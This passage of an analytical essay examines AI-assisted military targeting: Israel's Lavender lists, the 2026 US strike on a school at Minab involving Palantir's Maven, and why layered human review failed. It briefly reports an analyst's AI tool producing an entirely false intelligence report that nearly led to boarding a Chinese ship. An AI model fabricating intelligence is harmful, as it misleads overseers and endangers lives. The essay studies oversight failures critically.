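| Checking identity | Confirm that a junior suspect is a man | An analyst verifies every target independently |
| Estimating civilian deaths | Software takes the number of pre-war residents and subtracts the share thought to have fled | Staff use several methods, and commanders assess each strike individually |
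| Striking | Sometimes hours later, without checking that the target is still at home | New information can lead a commander to reconsider |
| Afterwards | No count of the dead when the target was junior | The military assesses the results of its strikes |

Much of the military's account describes what its directives require, while the officers describe what they did in particular weeks. Superiors can tell staff to skip an independent check even when a rule requires it. The military also argues that the people in *NAZA* saw only the early intelligence work, not the later reviews by lawyers and commanders. That may be true of some of them, but one of Abraham's 2024 sources claimed to have personally authorised the bombing of hundreds of homes. Later reviewers could also catch a mistaken identity only if they looked at the evidence for the identification.

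### What the numbers imply

Four of the six officers said that Lavender had marked some 37,000 people. If reviewers checked every name once and took as long as B., the whole list would need

37,000 × 20 seconds = 740,000 seconds, or about 206 hours

Lack of time is a weak explanation for such short checks. At 20 seconds each, ten people working eight hours a day could check all 37,000 names in under three days, and 60 names would take one officer 20 minutes. Spending ten minutes on each name would have taken about 6,200 hours, or a little over two weeks for 50 reviewers. A proper examination might need much longer than ten minutes, and B. may have spent the rest of the day on other steps. But one officer who defended the practice said that a junior militant was not worth the manpower and time.

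If 10 per cent of the names were wrong, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people, but the true number could be quite different. If the staff had sampled 300 names, for example, sampling error alone would give a range of roughly 7 to 13 per cent for the error rate, or 2,600 to 4,800 people. B. described 37,000 as the peak and said that the total rose whenever the army lowered the threshold. People with lower scores are presumably less likely to be militants, so an error rate measured at one threshold may be too low for a longer list.

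It is also unclear what counted as an error. Abraham writes in one place that the sample was checked for affiliation with Hamas, and in another that the 10 per cent were not members of its military wing. A police officer might be affiliated with Hamas without belonging to its military wing, and so count as an error only under the second definition. A source who had worked with Lavender's developers said that its training data included employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers, which made it more likely to mark civilians. No independent body has audited the error rate.

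The figure of 3,700 is also not a count of deaths, because the army did not attack everyone Lavender marked. B. said that "we took out thousands of people", but the sources disagree about how long this lasted. E. said the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after a week or two. Others said the army approved Lavender's lists only around then, and then expanded the bombing. If E. is right, the lists may have had a smaller part in the deaths than the figure of 37,000 suggests.

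According to The Times of Israel's *NAZA's claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave*, an interviewee in the film *NAZA* gave higher figures, putting the error rate at 15 per cent and saying that Lavender had linked 60,000 to 70,000 phone numbers to Hamas. That would mean 9,000 to 10,500 numbers wrongly linked, but possibly fewer people, since one person can have several phones. The newspaper criticises the film for giving too little information to judge how speakers knew what they claimed, and for subtitles that made some statements more definite than the original Hebrew.

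### How the officers described their part

B. said that he had "zero added value as a human", apart from being a stamp of approval. He still preferred the software to the judgement of a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He said that everyone there had lost people on 7 October, and that the machine "did it coldly", which "made it easier".

The survey of American troops in Iraq suggests that he had a reason to distrust grieving soldiers. In the experiment with 2,015 Israeli personnel, vengefulness was among the traits associated with approving more strikes, according to a reader's summary on Schneier on Security. But taking the decision away from an angry reviewer does not remove anger from the process. One of the other officers thought the policy itself had an element of revenge, and another used the word revenge to describe the atmosphere in the army after 7 October. People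 set the threshold and the limit on civilian deaths in that atmosphere, and the software applied them.

Several of Bandura's mechanisms of moral disengagement have close parallels in the testimony:

- Responsibility moved to the software and to the people who had approved it. Sources said they had to treat Lavender's output as an order, and that the army treated mistakes "statistically".
- The film's title is the Hebrew abbreviation for collateral damage. Staff attached it to a number, so that "20 NAZA" meant 20 expected civilian deaths.
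- One source called low-ranking suspects "garbage targets", but considered bombing them more ethical than toppling evacuated tower blocks as a deterrent.
- The army stopped checking whom it had killed in strikes on junior suspects. One source said that staff moved straight on to the next target.

These parallels do not show what any individual was thinking. B.'s description of himself as a stamp may simply be accurate, like the low ratings that Berberian's participants gave when they had only pressed a button. In the last example, the army rather than the officer put the consequences out of sight. Some sources took responsibility. One had added about 1,200 people to a home-tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen, and later called this "a serious decision I made". Another agreed to be interviewed after the air force bombed a building when the last sign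 of the target was seven hours old. The target had left, and two other families with children were inside.

The people in *NAZA* also differed in how they felt about their work. According to Anews' *Oscar-winning directors NAZA reveals secret Israeli military systems behind Gaza killings* (2026), Abraham said at the premiere that some spoke with remorse, some with indifference and some with pride. Los Angeles Times' *Troubling documentary 'NAZA' details Israel's AI-assisted airstrikes in Gaza* (2026) finds little emotion or remorse and quotes one person as saying, "My role is technical." WBOI's *Cloaked in anonymity, Israeli soldiers describe mass civilian killings in 'NAZA'* (2026) mentions guilt and regret as well as people who saw themselves as cogs. Film-makers choose which answers to keep, and people who see nothing wrong with their work have less reason to talk to a critical journalist.

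One account is relevant to Coeckelbergh's hope that watching people's daily lives creates empathy. In an essay in Los Tiempos' *NAZA* (2026), the directors describe an officer who knew of hundreds of cases in which a family was living normally, with a man talking to his wife, a television on or a baby crying. He ordered the bombing anyway, explaining that the goal was to destroy. If this is accurate, he was attentive and well informed, and a longer look at each family would not have changed his decision.

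### Whether commanders or software set the pace

Many of the decisions that made the bombing so deadly had little to do with Lavender. *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* (2026) describes an investigation based on dozens of military records and more than 100 interviews. It found that an order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October let mid-ranking officers approve attacks on low-ranking fighters even at the risk of killing 20 civilians. The army did not let officers adopt Lavender's lists automatically until about two weeks later.

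The military denies that its directives gave automatic approval for a fixed number of civilian deaths. It says such numbers determined how senior the approving officer had to be, and that the officer still had to weigh the expected harm against the military advantage. Abraham's sources said nobody weighed the two for junior suspects. Peter Gersten, a US general who helped run the air war against Islamic State, said the limit on civilian deaths in a strike targeting a low-level commander was typically zero, and that a strike expected to kill 15 civilians needed special permission from the head of Central Command.

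B. gave the clearest evidence that policy controlled the pace of attacks. B. said that after the first week, the limit on civilian deaths per junior suspect fell from 15 to five. Attacks then became very difficult, because the officers could not bomb a house when the whole family was home. Later the army raised the limit again. He also said that on days when targets ran out, superiors shouted for more and the officers lowered Lavender's threshold to supply them.

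Software still made such a campaign much easier. Staff could build cases by hand against a few dozen commanders, but not quickly against tens of thousands of people. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said that another system, The Gospel, which marks buildings, had produced 100 targets in one day in 2021, compared with 50 per year previously. Those figures count proposed targets, not strikes, and one day in wartime is a poor guide to a year. But a constant supply of names can change how officers regard each one. An officer called C. said that if an attack fell through, "you immediately move on to the next target", because another 36,000 were waiting. The software also gave junior staff more power. The source who added 1,200 people to the tracking system did so without an order.

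In the *Black Box Warfare* experiment, Israeli personnel trusted software less than human analysts. This seems to contradict the account of officers rubber-stamping Lavender's targets, but the participants could decide for themselves, whereas Abraham's sources said the army had told them to accept Lavender's judgement. Their account is therefore poor evidence of automation bias, because people who follow an instruction not to check a machine's output may not particularly trust it. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that Lavender gives operators the option of deferring to it, which leaves less room to contest a decision, but according to the sources, officers had little choice about deferring.

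This distinction affects which remedy would help. Training officers to question software would do little if their superiors forbid or discourage questions. Better software would have protected only some of the victims, because even if Lavender had never marked the wrong man, the limit of 15 or 20 civilian deaths would still have allowed strikes that killed the families of the men it correctly identified. Rehak goes too far, however, in treating the limits as a minimum number of deaths, since a strike within a limit of 20 might kill only the target.

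## The school strike at Minab in February 2026

The officers who used Lavender described checks that lasted seconds. The review before the American attack on a primary school at Minab, in southern Iran, was much longer, but none of the analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders involved stopped the attack.

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on the morning of 28 February 2026. An Iranian governor quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) said the strike on the school came at about 10.45, around an hour into the war. Two US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the two-storey Shajareh Tayyebeh school and its grounds. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the most powerful of Iran's armed forces.

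The fullest account of how this happened is a Bloomberg investigation from September 2026, which the Los Angeles Times carried as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It relies on anonymous officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal inquiry and described an accumulation of small failures. The inquiry began in March, and the officials said it had been all but complete for months. In late November, O'Connor (2026) reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the Pentagon had still not released the findings. Without them, outsiders cannot check what the officials said or left out.

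The number of dead is also uncertain. In March The Philadelphia Inquirer gave at least 175, and UN News (2026) quoted the chair of a UN fact-finding mission as saying more than 168. Later counts are lower. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports 156 dead according to Minab's prosecutor and 157, including 123 children, according to independent investigators. The prosecutor's list of 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver and a pharmacy technician adds up to 155. The UN mission's September report, summarised in Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026), gives more than 150 dead, about 120 of them children. Some news reports still use 168, but 155 to 157 seems best supported.

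### From naval base to target

The school occupied land that had once been part of the IRGC compound, and US intelligence had classified the site as military. According to an Amnesty International analysis cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), a wall separating the school from the base appeared between 2013 and 2016. A satellite image from 2018 showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The school also had a website.

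In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not connected to the database that the military uses to develop targets, so the analyst's notes never reached the people planning strikes. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* identifies that database as MIDB, a system from the 1980s that still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected its entry.

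Outdated satellite images may have kept officials from noticing the mistake. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that targeting officials used seven-year-old satellite imagery that did not show the school. But an image from 2019 should have shown the walls and the pitch that commercial satellites had recorded by 2018. The imagery may have been older or less sharp than reported, or whoever examined it may have mistaken the school for part of a base. In the second case, newer images would have helped only if someone had compared them closely with old ones.

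Before the attack, planners entered the site, still labelled as an IRGC facility, into the Maven Smart System, planning and command software made by the American company Palantir. Maven combines more than 150 streams of data, such as satellite imagery and radar, in one program for commanders. Albergotti (2026) adds in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that Maven can suggest targets and help staff rank them and choose munitions. It also uses Claude, Anthropic's language model, to scan and summarise documents. Staff had once needed hours to prepare a list of proposed targets, but with Maven much of that work took minutes. The Minab site was among the recommended targets for the first day.

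Published accounts differ on how much the software contributed to choosing targets. The Decoder reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti's sources, mostly former military officials, say that the compound would have been a "deliberate" target, taken from a list that people had compiled over decades, and that the military mainly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. Both accounts could be right if Maven ranked sites that people had listed years earlier. No published account shows that AI found the school and proposed it as a new target.

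The proposal then went to human reviewers. In the US military's targeting process, which it calls the kill chain, intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers and commanders traditionally all take part before a launch crew fires. According to The New Indian Express's summary of Bloomberg's findings, confidence in the military label stayed high at every stage. Albergotti's sources said the building would have come off the list if anyone had identified it as a school.

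It is unclear whether two further checks took place. In the last day or two before a strike, reviewers usually look at each target again, and can ask for software to compare images pixel by pixel if something seems odd. Commanders can also order target vetting, an optional check of whether the underlying intelligence is accurate. A former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable to skip vetting for the opening day of a campaign, but nobody has said publicly whether Central Command (Centcom), which ran the attack, ordered it.

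Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, said in March that AI helped reduce hours or days of work to seconds, but that a human always made the final decision on what to strike. *AI at war in Iran* (Harding, 2026) quotes him and gives a figure of 5,500 strikes in the first 11 days. Nothing published about Minab contradicts Cooper. The people who approved the target were wrong about what it was.

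### Why nobody caught the mistake

Albergotti's sources blame the people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs. Their argument is strong as an account of where the error came from, because the wrong label was years old and a planner working from a paper list would have found it there too. They also argue that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since an internet search could have revealed the school, and even Iranian business listings included it.

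That last argument also helps explain what went wrong with the software. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said that some Centcom personnel had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it was unclear why. If so, they took the lack of a warning to mean that the record was sound. Skitka's students made the same kind of omission error when their aid failed to announce an event. But the evidence here is much thinner, because the officials did not say how many people held this belief or whether any of them had reviewed the Minab site.

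A Palantir spokesperson said that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Palantir has an interest in saying so, but the denial fits what is known, because Maven may have worked as designed. The denial leaves open whether staff misunderstood that design. Two people familiar with Palantir's Pentagon contracts told Bloomberg that users of such tools often develop a working understanding that differs from the contract. Palantir also had employees inside Centcom's headquarters to keep the software running, so it had some opportunity to notice any misunderstanding.

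Cuts to civilian protection removed another chance to find the school. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon's civilian-harm units, and Centcom's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from the team reviewed the site, although such reviews had become routine, if not mandatory. Commanders had also decided not to involve the team in planning. It is unclear whether a full team would have caught the error. Ten people examining 1,000 targets in a few days would have had 100 each. But their job included mapping the civilians around a target, so they would have had a reason to look beyond the target database.

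All the reviewers were rushed. The Trump administration demanded an overwhelming assault, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to The New Indian Express, the collapse of diplomatic talks left only days to assess and approve the targets. But haste cannot explain why the label had stayed wrong since at least 2019, and the schedule did not rule out a simple check. Searching the internet for five minutes about each of 1,000 sites would take about 83 hours, or one working day for 10 or 11 people. The main problem was probably that nobody was assigned to do this, rather than a lack of time.

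Correcting the old record is the only change that would almost certainly have prevented the strike. Better staffing, more time and a clearer understanding of Maven would each have improved the odds of noticing the error. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the system, told reporters that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also called targeting a neglected career and said that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to fill posts. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI amplifies such failures by changing the conditions in which people exercise judgement. That explanation fits Minab better than the claim that AI chose the school or the claim that AI had nothing to do with the strike.

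### Recklessness without doubt

The UN mission held the United States responsible as an organisation. In its report, released on 17 September, it found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. For the whole report, which also covers Iran's killing of protesters, the mission interviewed 73 people and studied satellite images, photographs and video. Truthout's *UN Inquiry Finds US Strike on Minab, Iran, That Killed 123 Children* quotes the mission's conclusion that the school was "the intended point of impact", since missiles had hit it more than once. That conclusion rules out a stray missile but is consistent with the school having been mislabelled.

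According to The Times of Israel's *UN mission*, the report says that the United States struck while aware of a substantial risk that the building was civilian. This can be reconciled with Bloomberg's account of reviewers who were confident throughout, because an organisation can know that its records are unreliable while each member trusts the record on the screen. Target data used in Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old, and the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, had criticised the database system in 2020. Senior officials had good reason to expect some mistakes among 1,000 targets, even if no reviewer suspected this one.

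Lawyers disagree about whether that amounts to a war crime. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) rejects the mission's reasoning. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make a convincing case. The mission is not a court. The White House said the body that created it had "accomplished nothing for human rights", according to The Business Times' *UN mission cites possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

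### Reviewers who share one source

A target that passes five reviewers seems safer than one that passes a single reviewer, but how much safer depends on what evidence the reviewers examine. If each has a 20 per cent chance of missing a mistaken target, and they examine separate evidence and make unrelated errors, the chance that all five miss it is 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000.

Now suppose that they all read the same record. Let *s* be the chance that the record is wrong in a way that hides the mistake from everybody, *m* the chance that a reviewer misses a mistake that the record does not hide, and *n* the number of reviewers. Then

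P(all miss) = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *m*ⁿ

Adding reviewers reduces only the second part. The table uses invented numbers, with *s* at 15 per cent and *m* set so that a single reviewer still misses 20 per cent of mistakes.

| Reviewers | Mistakes missed with separate evidence | Mistakes missed with one shared record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 15.3% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 15.0% |

The two groups of reviewers would do equally well if tested one at a time, but when reviewers share a record, the last three add almost nothing. At Minab, the analysts' label seems to have reached the later stages unchanged, so each approval repeated the first judgement. A commander could easily have read several approvals as strong evidence, although they all came from one old entry. The second Patriot battery in 2003 was a weak check for much the same reason.

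Division of labour makes this worse, because later reviewers often consider questions other than whether the file is right. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) describes British practice, in which a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser considers whether it would be wise. Both can do so carefully and still approve a strike on a school if the file lists it as a naval base. To catch that error, someone has to check the file against another source.

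In the 2010 Uruzgan strike, the crew heard that children might be present and argued about it, but no published account suggests that anyone approving the Minab strike knew there were children to consider. Without that knowledge, they had no reason to feel moral concern about harming children. Bandura's mechanisms of moral disengagement may still have operated among the senior officials who cut the staff responsible for looking for civilians, but no published testimony from the reviewers or those officials shows this.

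### Asking Maven to check itself

After the strike, Palantir gave Maven new functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for anything that would disqualify the target, and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. Nobody has published how many mistakes they find or miss, or how often they raise false alarms. Some targeting experts want software to also compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and refer any discrepancy to a person.

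This can repair the problem only if the software reads more than the target database. If it rereads the database alone, it will find the same wrong label faster. The analyst's 2019 remarks, a current map or a school website would give it evidence that the reviewers lacked, and it could check 1,000 sites without the lapses that fatigue causes in people. Comparing a label with a map is tedious and people tend to skip it, so it makes sense to use software for it.

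The new functions could also deepen the reliance that officials blamed for the strike. Staff who expected Maven to warn them about stale intelligence were mistaken in February. They would now be partly right, so they might trust the absence of a warning more. Suppose that 1,000 proposed targets include ten mistakes, and that reviewers working alone find five. If reviewers stop looking and rely on the software, three mistakes get through if it finds seven, but seven get through if it finds only three. The functions are therefore worth having even with complacent reviewers, provided that they catch more mistakes than careful reviewers would have caught without them. An armed force could test this by planting known errors, such as clinics and schools on former military land, in a training list.

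Summers also wants AI to strengthen oversight as well as speed up targeting, but argues that allied governments should first agree which judgements humans will still make. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He said that AI that simply copies current military tasks can speed up these errors, and that militaries rarely ask for features that would prevent them.

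The Pentagon expanded Maven's role before its own inquiry was complete. Hudson writes that the system supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran, and that during the inquiry it received a designation meant to secure its funding and extend its use across the military. Hudson contrasts this with the "error budget" in software engineering, under which a company whose failures exceed an agreed level stops releasing new versions until it understands the cause. Suspending a command system in wartime is riskier than pausing a website update, but the military could, for example, have suspended only strikes on fixed targets whose records nobody had checked for years, with little disruption to a campaign planned in advance.

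### A Chinese ship and the strikes in Somalia

People supplied the false information at Minab and software passed it on, but in another incident during the Iran war, AI may have introduced the error. CNN reported on 18 September 2026 that the US military had prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had used AI to produce the report, which was entirely false. Military aircraft were already in the air when someone discovered the error, and one source thought the incident had almost started a war.

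Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, says this was apparently a textbook example of automation bias. That may be so, but CNN's account does not explain how the analyst used AI or whether contrary evidence was available. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now studies crises at Stanford University, told Keating that poor analysts failed to question their sources long before AI. In her view, AI makes it easier to feel confident while seeing less of where the information came from. Somebody stopped the operation in time, and knowing what prompted them would be at least as useful as knowing how the analyst went wrong.

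Evidence from many strikes would be better than evidence from single incidents, but little exists. In *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) looked at Somalia, where US forces began using early Maven software in December 2017. The software used computer vision to pick out people and vehicles in drone video. Shabibi found that civilian harm increased after the software arrived, and found no evidence that the software had reduced harm.

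The comparison cannot show that Maven caused the increase. The number of strikes that used its algorithms is classified, so nobody outside the military can separate those strikes from the rest. Anything else that changed around the same time, such as the rules for attacks or their frequency, could also explain the increase. Still, the analysis counts against the claim that AI had made American strikes in Somalia safer. Supporting that claim would require data that the Pentagon has not released.

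Shabibi also describes a case from Syria in 2019, drawing on Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. During the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the software detected a vehicle that the military's human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The survivor, a man called Barakat, says he and his two friends were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. The friends died and Barakat lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim. If he is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle and the fatal mistake was about who was in it, so a more accurate detector would not have prevented it.

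### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The main American rule on human control of weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. According to Military Times, its 2023 version requires that commanders and operators of fully or partly autonomous weapons be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The strike on Minab probably met that requirement as worded, because people chose where the missiles would land and any of several people could have objected. The directive governs the design of weapons, and Maven is planning software, so the directive probably does not cover the part of the process that officials criticised.

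Witnesses raised this gap in September 2026 before Congress's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission. Military Times reports that Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told members, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She said people who make the final decision often lack the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation.

The reviewers at Minab had the authority to remove a school from the target list. Time was short, but they probably had enough for a basic search. They lacked correct information, or a reason to look for it. A standard that requires only that a person be able to exercise judgement does not address this problem, because a reviewer can think carefully and freely about a false description. A minimum review time for each target would have helped only if the reviewers had used it to consult something other than the same file.

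A standard is also hard to enforce when nobody records how people reached their decisions. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon on 12 March whether it had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed that the Pentagon's annual reports on civilian casualties state whether AI was involved, which the law does not currently require. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, wanted the military to check after operations whether AI-assisted systems had identified targets correctly. The Pentagon's capacity for such work has been shrinking. Its inspector general found in May that the department had lost or reassigned staff who worked on civilian harm, stopped funding a platform for data on it, and let a senior steering committee stop meeting.

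Feldstein cautioned against treating AI as the source of every problem, since it can also verify intelligence and detect changes in imagery. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, wanted policymakers to ask how a system fails and whether anyone can audit its decisions. An audit of the Minab strike would have to trace the label back through Maven to the entry in the old database, and establish why the 2019 remarks had not led anyone to change it.

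The hearing opened with a story from Kirkuk, Iraq, in 2004, when the squad leader Nick Ellison had seconds to decide whether to shoot two young men who were firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and told his soldiers to hold their fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. Ellison had far less time than the reviewers of the Minab target, but he had fresh evidence of his own. Someone reviewing a building in another country cannot make eye contact with the people there, but can check a current photograph or the school's website. The US military could make target vetting compulsory and require it to include a source outside the target database. Planners who want to hit 1,000 targets in a day would then have to start vetting earlier or begin with a shorter list.
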